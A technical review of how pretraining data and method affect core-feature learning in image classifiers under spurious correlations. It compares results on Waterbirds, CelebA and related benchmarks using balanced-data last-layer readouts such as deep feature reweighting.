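# How pretraining data and method affect core features under spurious correlations

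## Core features, spurious features and the balanced-data readout

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. Almost all current ones are neural networks, which get their numerical weights by training on labeled pictures. Training favors any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns unrelated to what the labels mean. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that detects grass will label most cows correctly but mislabel a cow standing on sand.

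A *core feature* is a property that defines the label, and a *spurious feature* is one that accompanies the label in the training data but doesn't define it. Here the animal's shape is core and the grass is spurious. A network that misses the cow on sand may not represent the cow's shape well enough, or it may represent the shape in usable form but give it too little weight relative to the grass in the last step of its calculation. Both failures produce the same error, but the first requires better features and the second only a new weighting. Whether training starts from random weights or from weights pretrained on a large image collection mainly affects the features, so judging that choice requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the final weighting.

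### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of Caltech-UCSD Birds photos and pasting them onto landscapes from the Places dataset. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird". The bird is the core feature, and the background, water or land, is the spurious one. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from non-blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature.

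A *group* is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so each dataset has four groups. The training and validation counts below are from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), and the test counts are from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73%) | 467 | 2,255 |
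| Landbird on water | 184 (4%) | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1%) | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22%) | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 (44%) | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 (41%) | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 (14%) | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 (1%) | 182 | 180 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations* (Mehta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) also mislabel the Waterbirds counts. Both describe the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 1,057 as landbirds on land. That would make landbirds on water the rarest group, but the rarest group is actually waterbirds on land.

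In each Waterbirds class, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. It would misclassify every image in the two *minority groups*, which are the groups that are rare in training and in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss without using group labels, so the 240 images in these groups have little influence on training.

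The CelebA shortcut runs mostly from male to "non-blond". About 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, so a male face is strong evidence for that label. A female face is much weaker evidence about hair color, since about 24% of the women are blond. Relying on the shortcut therefore hurts accuracy on blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues generated the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could put half of each class on the "wrong" background in the validation and test sets. CelebA keeps its official split, which has only 180 blond men in the test set. An accuracy near 90% on 180 images has a standard error above two percentage points, compared with about 1.2 points for the 642 images in a waterbird group, so small gaps between networks on CelebA may be noise. Waterbirds has labeling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity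 Sets* (2025) names three landbird species that the dataset labels as waterbirds, the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, so a network that correctly classifies these birds as landbirds is marked wrong.

### Backbone, head and worst-group accuracy

A classifier network consists of a *backbone* and a *head*. The backbone is every layer before the last, a function e that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = e(x), the network's features. The head, h, is the last layer. With two classes, it computes a score w·z + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the sign of the score determines the label. The whole classifier is h(e(x)). In ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network used as the default on both datasets, z has 2,048 entries.

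The word "feature" has two meanings here. A core feature is a property of the picture, while the features in z are numbers. The shape of a bird may affect hundreds of those numbers, and any one number may depend on both the bird and the water behind it.

*Worst-group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy of any group. Papers usually report it with a mean accuracy that weights each group by its share of the training data, and the two can differ widely. For example, a ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had a mean accuracy of 98.1% and a WGA of 74.9%.

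The same team tested where such a network fails by training it on Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation, then testing it on the ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain gray. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the gray ones. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on gray, only one point higher. Even when the team removed both minority groups from the training data, WGA was still 94% on gray, though it fell to 38.4% on ordinary images. So the network had learned to recognize the bird, but the background could outweigh it in the output. Consistent with this, the network's score for a full image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

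### Starting points

All of those networks started from existing pretrained weights. The weights that matter in this literature differ in their pretraining data and training signal.

- *Random weights.* The network learns everything from the task's own images.
- *ImageNet-1k.* About 1.3 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 object labels. This is the default starting point on Waterbirds and CelebA.
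- *ImageNet-21k.* The larger collection behind ImageNet-1k, with some 14 million photographs and about 21,000 categories, many of them narrow. Some papers call it ImageNet-22k.
- *Hashtags.* The network predicts the tags that people attached to their own pictures online, which are plentiful and noisy. The main example is SWAG, short for "Supervised Weakly through hashtAGs".
- *Captions.* A network for images and a network for text train together until matching pictures and captions get similar features. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known case.
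- *Self-supervision.* The training signal comes from the images alone. The network may have to give two crops of one photograph similar features, or fill in missing patches.

A user can then train only a new head and leave the pretrained backbone unchanged, which keeps the features *frozen*, or continue training all the weights on the new task, which is called *full fine-tuning*.

### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

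To measure a backbone separately from its head, one can replace the head with a new one fitted on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. This is a *balanced-data readout*. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which usually works as follows.

1. Pass the validation images through the backbone and store the features of each. These images played no part in training the backbone.
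2. Standardize: shift and scale each feature so that it has mean zero and standard deviation one over these images.
3. Keep every image from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the resulting balanced set, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with fresh random draws, average the ten sets of weights, and use the averaged head on the test images.

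With labels y of +1 or −1, step 4 finds the w and b that minimize

‖w‖₁ + C · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constant C sets how much a good fit counts against small weights. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1. They fitted on half of the validation data, picked the value with the best WGA on the other half, and then refitted on all of it.

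Balancing removes the shortcut's advantage, because each background appears equally often with each kind of bird and a rule based only on the background gets exactly half the images right. It also leaves little data. The smallest Waterbirds validation group has 133 images, so each balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532 images against 2,048 features. With more features than images, a linear head can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled, so a perfect fit doesn't show whether the head has found the bird. The L1 penalty helps by setting many weights to exactly zero, which leaves the head fewer ways to fit by accident. Without it, WGA fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging also helped on CelebA, where a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

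Those gaps come from the fitting procedure alone, with the backbone unchanged, and they are as large as many of the differences papers report between pretrained networks. So two readout scores are comparable only if their heads were fitted in the same way.

The choice of held-out images has a similar effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the fine-tuned backbone's training data, WGA was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% when they used validation images. A fine-tuned network produces somewhat different features for minority images it has trained on than for new ones, so the head learns from features that don't match those of the test images. A frozen backbone avoids this problem because it hasn't trained on either set of images.

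### One network, four accuracies

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k has four different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, depending on whether the backbone is frozen and which data the head is trained on.

| Backbone | Head | WGA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fitted on the biased training data | 69.7% | Mehta and colleagues |
| Frozen | Fitted on balanced data | 88.7% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
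| Fine-tuned | Learned during fine-tuning | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned | Fitted on balanced data | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

The 69.7% comes from a *biased-data linear probe*, a new head trained on frozen features using the original training set with its spurious correlation intact. A user gets this accuracy by adapting the network with little compute and no group labels. It reflects both the content of the features and the effect of the biased data on the head. The 88.7% isolates the content, measuring how much information about birds can be read linearly from a network that has never trained on Waterbirds. The 74.9% is *original-head accuracy*, the result of ordinary fine-tuning without later correction, and it also reflects both the features and how the head weights them. The 92.9% measures the content of the features after fine-tuning.

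Two of these numbers can be compared fairly only if they share a backbone or a readout. The 88.7% and 92.9% results use the same readout on different backbones, so the 4.2-point difference is an estimate of what fine-tuning added to the features. The 74.9% and 92.9% results use the same backbone, so the 18-point difference is due to a badly weighted head. Comparing 88.7% with 74.9% could lead a reader to conclude that fine-tuning ruins core features, and comparing 69.7% with 92.9% could lead them to credit fine-tuning with a 23-point gain. Both conclusions would be unsound because the backbone and the readout change together.

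Even the fair comparisons are inexact. The 69.7% is from another team, who trained the head by gradient descent for 20 epochs with no L1 penalty, so the 19-point gap between the two frozen rows reflects the fitting method as well as the balance of the data. Original-head accuracy also varies widely with training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues tried eight settings of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and augmentation on Waterbirds, and original-head WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while the balanced readout stayed between 88.0% and 93.1%. The readout is much more stable, but its 5.1-point range is still larger than the 4.2-point gain from fine-tuning, which makes that gain fragile on this dataset.

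Group DRO is a training method that uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that its advantage over standard training comes from a better last layer and hardly at all from better features. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.7% and standard training 68.9%. When they fitted a new last layer on balanced data to each backbone, standard training scored 91.1% and group DRO 89.9%. They found the same pattern on their other datasets.

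### Limits of the readout

The readout measures *linear decodability*. If a backbone encodes the difference between a duck and a warbler in a way that no weighted sum can extract, the score will be low even though the information is there. A more flexible readout doesn't easily fix this, because there are so few images to train it on. Kirichenko and colleagues got 90.7% when they retrained the last residual block as well as the head on balanced Waterbirds data, against 93.1% for the head alone. Retraining all layers from scratch gave 35.6%. Izmailov and colleagues also acknowledge that DFR may not find the best linear head, so its score is best treated as a lower bound on what a linear head could do.

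Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain one way that logistic regression with a squared (L2) penalty on the weights can come to favor spurious features. If v is the weight vector after rescaling every principal direction of the features to unit variance, the penalty becomes Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ, where λₖ is the original variance along direction k. Directions with large variance are therefore penalized less, whether or not they carry core features, and spurious features such as backgrounds tend to lie along them. Standardizing each feature doesn't fix this, because a few hundred standardized features that all respond to water still add up to one direction of very large variance. Whitening, which also removes the correlations between features, makes the penalty the same in every direction.

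In a synthetic test with 1,000 training points and a spurious feature five times the scale of the core feature, whitening made WGA nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than samples. The derivation does not apply exactly to DFR because DFR uses an L1 penalty, but Holstege and colleagues report that whitening can improve DFR too.

The group balance of the held-out set matters even more. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even without group-balanced data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the balance was worse.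 A readout trained on a partly balanced set therefore still carries some of the original bias, and its score will understate the core features. Equal groups are not always best, because on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, WGA fell as the ratio approached 1.

Retraining the head on balanced data does not guarantee that it ignores the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to Waterbirds and to skin lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In the skin data, the label is benign or malignant, and the spurious feature is a colored patch on the patient's skin, which appears in almost half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group of malignant images with patches, they pasted patches onto 60 validation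 images and 479 test images.

| ISIC group | Original head | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the "worst group" as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, and DFR raises that group's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%. Under the usual definition, which takes the lowest accuracy of any group both before and after retraining, WGA rises only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch now have the lowest accuracy. On Waterbirds the two definitions nearly agree. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rises from 72.9% to 92.6%, and the lowest group afterwards is landbirds on water, at 91.3%.

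After DFR, malignant lesions with a patch are the easiest group to classify. If the head still treated the patch as a sign of "benign", they would be harder to classify than malignant lesions without one. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones, so the head could use signs of pasting as a clue to malignancy. This would be a spurious feature of the balanced set, and balancing by group would not remove it.

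The more direct evidence in the study comes from heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction. In some images the retrained head still relied on the patch, though less than before. Le and colleagues also looked at single entries of z, which they call neurons. Some responded only to the lesion, some only to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and some to both. A mixed neuron focused on the lesion in a clean image but on the patch when one was present. DFR was good at discarding the purely spurious neurons, with 96% of the head's weights ending at zero on the skin data and 65% on Waterbirds, but it kept some of the mixed ones. The examples are few, and the team warns that such heat maps may be inaccurate and that the skin results may not extend to other data.

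A simpler measurement by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests the same. On composite photographs showing objects from nine ImageNet classes against random backgrounds, their baseline head predicted the background's class instead of the object's in 14.8% of cases. A readout trained on randomized backgrounds still did so in 11.2% of cases.

However, a head may need a nonzero weight on a background neuron to cancel out the background. Suppose one neuron encodes bird plus background and another encodes background alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the bird. Whether a head relies on a spurious feature depends on how its output changes when that feature changes, which counting zero weights doesn't measure.

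### Reading out the spurious feature

The same procedure can measure how well a backbone represents the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues kept the balanced set and the fitting recipe but trained the new head to predict the background instead of the bird, or gender instead of hair color. They call this s-DFR and report its worst-group accuracy. For a ResNet-50 they fine-tuned on Waterbirds without data augmentation, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for predicting the background, compared with 91.1% for predicting the bird in their standard runs.

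One set of features can thus encode both the bird and the background at full strength. The two readouts, combined with the original head's accuracy, help locate a failure. If the bird is readable but the original head does badly on minority groups, the problem is how that head weights the features. If the bird is not readable, the problem is more likely in the backbone. A high background score shows that a head could use the background, but not that any particular head does. A low score for either the bird or the background is inconclusive, because the features may encode the information in a form that a linear readout misses.

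Which feature is spurious depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. A network trained on this task in the standard way relied on the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary test images and 93.1% on images with the birds removed.

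## Training from random weights compared with starting from a pretrained network

Almost every Waterbirds result so far comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset from random weights and applied the same balanced-data readout. The table compares the WGA of these networks with that of the pretrained ones.

| Starting weights | Backbone | Head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
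|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Trained on the task | Original | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Random | Trained on the task | Balanced readout | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | Fine-tuned | Original | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | Fine-tuned | Balanced readout | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | Frozen | Balanced readout | 88.7% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, the readout lifts the random-start network by 47 points, from 6.9% to 53.9%. This rise requires very little information about birds, because with two classes random guessing would score about 50% in every group. The problem here is in the backbone. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raises readout accuracy by 39 points, while fine-tuning the ImageNet backbone rather than freezing it adds 4 points.

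On CelebA, the two trained backbones are much closer. Their 3.3-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs, and if blond men are the worst group, it amounts to six of that group's 180 test images. Both networks score below 50% with their original heads and gain more than 40 points with new ones, so their errors come mainly from the head. The frozen ImageNet backbone does worst, 12 points below the one trained only on CelebA. A likely reason is that ImageNet-1k has many bird categories and none for hair color.

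### Does dataset size explain the difference?

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the contrast to dataset size. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, which they consider too few to learn a useful backbone from random weights. CelebA has 162,770, about 34 times as many.

This is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways. Hair color is a simple property that covers a large part of a portrait, while birds vary in pose, size and species. The rarest training group is also about 25 times larger in CelebA than in Waterbirds. The paper's settings for its pretrained networks imply about 15,000 weight updates on Waterbirds and 64,000 on CelebA, at a constant learning rate of 0.001. If the random-start networks used the same settings, the Waterbirds one may have trained too little.

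Two other experiments in the same paper come close to separating the effect of dataset size from that of the core feature's difficulty. In both, a whole ResNet-50 was trained only on group-balanced validation images, about 530 for Waterbirds and 730 for CelebA. Training from scratch gave a WGA of 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, while starting from ImageNet weights gave 89.3% and 84.4%. With the shortcut removed and the two datasets nearly equal in size, pretraining raised WGA by about 54 points for birds and only 7 for hair. The training recipes may have differed, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a network can learn hair color from 730 photographs rather than 163,000, so much of the difference between the datasets must come from the difficulty of the core feature.

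The size explanation could be tested directly by training random-start networks on CelebA subsets of 4,795 images, keeping the group proportions and the number of updates fixed. If size is the main cause, the balanced readout should fall toward 50%. The reverse test, enlarging Waterbirds, would need new photographs of birds, because pasting the same birds onto more backgrounds would add no information about birds.

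### Small networks on Dominoes and ColorMNIST

Training from random weights does not always produce poor core features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from random weights on *Dominoes* images, which stack one picture on top of another. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST and is the spurious feature. The bottom picture determines the label. Depending on the version of the dataset, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or truck from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The top picture agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

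At 100% correlation, the networks had a WGA of 0% with their original heads because they relied entirely on the digit at the top. At 95% and 99%, a balanced readout recovered the core feature on all three versions, nearly matching a network trained and tested on images with the top half blacked out. This held even for cars and trucks, where the team had 8,000 training images after setting aside a fifth of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10. For an easier task, then, a dataset less than twice the size of Waterbirds was enough.

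However, a readout can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the core feature. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1 develops detectors for strokes and edges, which may also separate coats from dresses. To measure this transfer, the team trained a network on the top halves alone and then fitted a balanced readout on the full images. The readout reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles.

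At 95% and 99% correlation, the networks trained on full images beat this control on every version, so they had learned the core feature. At 100%, only the digit version clearly beat it, with a readout of 99% against 92% for the control. The clothing readout was high but no better than the control's. The vehicle readout was comparable to the control's and not far above the 50% of random guessing, so decoding essentially failed. With a perfect shortcut, the simple feature predicts every training label correctly, so training does little to push the network toward learning a harder one.

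The results are more gradual on ColorMNIST. The dataset has five classes, each a pair of digits, and five colors, each of which goes with one class in training. A small convolutional network trains on it for five epochs.

| Color–class correlation | Original-head WGA | Balanced-readout WGA |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
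| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Standard training reaches 94.5% accuracy without any correlation. As the correlation rises to 95%, the original head gets much worse while the readout barely changes, so nearly all of the damage is in the head. At higher correlations the features deteriorate too. The readout's 77.3% accuracy at a perfect correlation is far above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, but some of it may not reflect anything the network learned about digits, because digit shapes are easy to decode and the transfer control covered only Dominoes.

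There is little theory on when a network will learn both features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a network trained on data whose label depends on an exclusive-or of the inputs, a quadratic function. The data also contain a simpler spurious feature. In this setting, the spurious feature competes with the core one during training and eventually suppresses it. The paper also notes that DFR assumes the network has learned both features, an assumption that so far lacks theoretical support.

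### Direct comparisons on the same images

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained several architectures from both random and pretrained weights. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10, where the shortcut was a handwritten digit blended into one corner of the image. For each dataset they made a clean version, where the shortcut carries no information about the label, and a skewed version, where they forced the shortcut to match the label in 15 of every 16 images and left it unchanged in the rest. The table gives average error on clean test images for ResNet-18. The CIFAR-10 results use the stronger of two digit blends.

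| Dataset | Random weights: clean → skewed | ImageNet weights: clean → skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.1% → 26.9% | 2.1% → 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.0% → 25.6% | 4.3% → 11.5% |
| CelebA | 6.3% → 11.3% | 5.9% → 11.3% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that training from scratch makes shortcut learning worse. Their results support this for Waterbirds and CIFAR-10, but not for CelebA. On the first two, the skew adds about three times as much error when training starts from random weights as when it starts from a pretrained network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, ten times as many as the standard Waterbirds, yet pretraining helps about as much on both. This is further evidence that dataset size does not fully explain the benefit.

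The 7.1% error on clean Waterbirds suggests that a random-start network can learn a good deal about birds when the background is useless, so the shortcut itself must account for part of the poor features. But that error is an average over all images, and less than a quarter of them show waterbirds. If all the errors fell on waterbirds, accuracy for that class would be only about 70%.

The study also separates the head from the backbone by training one head on clean data while the backbone beneath it learns from skewed data, using a stronger skew of 127 in 128 images. On Waterbirds, the skew added 29.6 points of error to a ResNet-18 trained from random weights and 16.1 points to the pretrained network. The clean head removed about two thirds of the added error in each case, leaving roughly 10 points for the random-start network and 5 for the pretrained one. By this measure, pretraining halved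 the damage to the features and reduced the damage from the head. This readout favors the features more than DFR does, because the new head trains on the full clean dataset instead of a few hundred held-out images. That may be one reason it shows a less severe failure than the 53.9% above.

### Pretraining and bias inside the training range

These gains seem to conflict with a rule of thumb from *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024), which is that pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the training data but does not correct bias within that data. The paper calls a change between training and test data *in-support* if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution. A new photograph of a waterbird on land is in-support because the Waterbirds training set contains some. A night photograph is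 *out-of-support* for a network trained only on daytime ones.

Their theoretical argument concerns logistic regression. Suppose the training inputs all lie in a subspace W of the feature space, and gradient descent starts from weights w₀. The gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so every update stays inside W, and the part of w₀ perpendicular to W never changes. Inside W the loss has a single minimum, w*, which training reaches from any starting point. The final weights are therefore

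ŵ = w* + P(w₀),

where P keeps only the part of w₀ perpendicular to W. For a test input inside W, the second term contributes nothing to the score, and the starting weights make no difference. For an input with a component outside W, they do. The result requires the loss to have a minimum, which excludes training sets that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured *effective robustness* to test whether deep networks behave similarly. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, so comparing shifted accuracy directly would favor the pretrained networks. They therefore fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy across networks trained from scratch, after transforming both accuracies with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Effective robustness is the amount by which a pretrained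 network's shifted accuracy exceeds that prediction.

They first compared 55 pretrained networks with 78 trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet, no pretrained network had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image–text pairs. On sketches of the same objects, some pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness.

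The next experiment introduced the shifts deliberately. In the first in-support shift, half of the ImageNet training images had a tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint, while all test images had random tints. In the second, the common classes became rare at test time and the rare ones common. For the out-of-support shifts, the team tinted images only at test time or turned them upside down. They compared two pretrained transformers, CLIP and AugReg, with a baseline vision transformer trained from scratch. They fully fine-tuned the pretrained models, in some cases after setting or training the head. The pretrained models' effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support ones.

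The pretrained networks did gain effective robustness in one case, when 90% of the training images had the class-specific tint instead of 50%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that with so few randomly tinted images, the test set is almost out-of-support, and pretraining helps a network generalize from the few it has seen. They interpret earlier findings on language models in the same way. Waterbirds, where few training images break the correlation, is closer to this case than to the main experiment.

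### Better features under a biased head

Considering the head and the backbone separately resolves most of the apparent conflict. Effective robustness measures a complete network, including the head it learned, so it can stay near zero even when pretraining has improved the features. On CelebA, for example, the random-start and pretrained networks of Kirichenko and colleagues have nearly the same mean accuracy, 95.7% and 95.3%, and pretraining raises original-head WGA by only 7 points, to 46.9%. With the balanced readout, the pretrained network's WGA rises to 88.3%.

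Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that a CLIP network fine-tuned on the full CelebA dataset was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned the same network on 64 images, all of women. Half were originals and half were copies with the hair edited from blond to non-blond or the reverse, so only hair color predicted the label. The resulting network had high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on such images also became more robust, but their accuracy stayed much lower even with many more examples. So the pretrained network could learn the task from a small unbiased sample, and training on the full CelebA dataset had led it to use gender instead of hair color.

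Pretraining and DFR can also be combined. On satellite images, where a network must handle both later years and underrepresented regions, the team found that each method gave some effective robustness and that using both gave more. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images.

The theorem doesn't rule out better features from pretraining either. It varies the starting weights of a linear classifier while holding the inputs fixed. Pretraining a deep network changes the features that the head receives, so each backbone gives its head a different regression problem with its own w*. The theorem is therefore compatible with the jump in original-head WGA on Waterbirds from 6.9% to 74.9%. Some of that jump would not count as effective robustness, because mean accuracy also rose, from 88.0% to 98.1%. Without a baseline line for Waterbirds, it is unclear how much of the jump would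 count.

### Which setup is the better model of shortcut reliance?

The main argument for training from random weights is that the experimenter knows every image the network has seen and can set the strength of the correlation and the number of counterexamples exactly. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that shortcuts depend on the order of learning, and that a network comes to rely on a low-level cue when the cue predicts labels reliably early in training. If so, this control matters because a pretrained network has already been through its early training on data chosen by someone else.

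In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in a dataset where 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. The network's predictions followed color when it was trained from random weights, but followed the animal when it started from ImageNet weights. The team attributes the latter result to the dogs and cats in ImageNet. An experimenter who tried only the pretrained network might have concluded that the color correlation was harmless.

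Lim and colleagues' explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a network's outputs on two images respond to a small change in its weights. In the simplest case, where the kernel stays constant and training minimizes squared error, the error along the kernel's i-th eigenvector shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λᵢ is the eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. The kernel depends on the starting weights, so pretraining can change which pattern the network learns first. They found that the random-start network's kernel was better aligned with color early and late in training, while the pretrained network's kernel was better aligned with the true labels throughout.

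The argument for studying pretrained networks is that people use them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which is typical of current work, uses an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds, CelebA and skin lesions, and a small LeNet-5 for the MNIST variants. As a result, comparisons between digit and photograph benchmarks often mix the effect of the dataset with the effects of the architecture and starting weights.

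Correcting only the head can fix a pretrained Waterbirds network, but a network trained from random weights may never learn to recognize birds, and then correcting the head is not enough. Training from random weights on a small dataset can cause other problems too. When Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 this way on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, it first labeled every image a landbird, because most training images are landbirds, and only later began to rely on the background.

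Random weights are therefore better for studying how a shortcut forms, as long as the network can learn the core feature from clean data, while pretrained weights are better for predicting how a deployed classifier will fail and which repair will work. Training both kinds of network on clean and skewed versions of the same images, as Tsoy and Konstantinov did, takes more training runs but shows whether a finding depends on the starting point. The standard Waterbirds training set is poorly suited to random-start experiments because a balanced readout scores only about 54%, which means there is almost no core feature to study.

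## What a pretrained network already holds before it sees the task

A frozen ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1k weights scored 88.7% on Waterbirds with a balanced readout, so its features could separate most waterbirds from landbirds before the network had trained on any Waterbirds images. Izmailov and colleagues tested how far this holds for other networks and for CelebA. They fine-tuned 78 networks on each dataset, including convolutional networks and vision transformers with several kinds of pretraining, and applied the balanced readout before and after fine-tuning. The difference between the two scores estimates what fine-tuning added to the features.

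### Before and after training

The table reports WGA with a balanced readout. ConvNeXt is a family of large convolutional networks from 2022, and ImageNet-22k is another name for ImageNet-21k. The two ResNet-50 results on CelebA are from Kirichenko et al., and the rest are from Izmailov et al.

| Dataset | Backbone | Pretraining | Training on the task | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | None | 88.2% |
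| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Full fine-tuning | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | None | 94.0% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | Full fine-tuning | 94.3% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | Full fine-tuning | 97.2% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | None | 73.1% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | Full fine-tuning | 88.3% |
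| CelebA | ConvNeXt XLarge | ImageNet-22k | None | 88.3% |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | Full fine-tuning | 92.2% |

On Waterbirds, training on the task added little or nothing for most networks. The ConvNeXt pretrained only on ImageNet-22k gained 0.3 points, which is about two images if its worst group is one of the 642-image waterbird groups. The ResNet-50 gained 4.7 points, reaching 92.9%. However, Kirichenko's team had reported the same 92.9% earlier, and the newer paper's ResNet-50 runs averaged 91.1%, which would put the gain at 2.9 points.

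The frozen ConvNeXt backbone had never trained on Waterbirds, yet it reached 94.0%, higher than any result on the dataset that the team knew of in the literature, including the 91% of group DRO with a ResNet-50. The comparison is uneven because the ConvNeXt is a much larger network and its head was trained on validation images.

The 97.2% comes from different pretrained weights, trained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k. The 3.2-point difference from 94.0% mostly reflects the choice of weights rather than training on Waterbirds.

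The two papers share their lead authors but interpret nearly the same ResNet-50 result differently. Kirichenko and colleagues write that fine-tuning is crucial on both datasets and that ImageNet features alone give poor results. The later paper calls the gain on Waterbirds very small for most models. The first description fits CelebA much better than Waterbirds, since fine-tuning improved the ResNet-50 by 15 points on CelebA.

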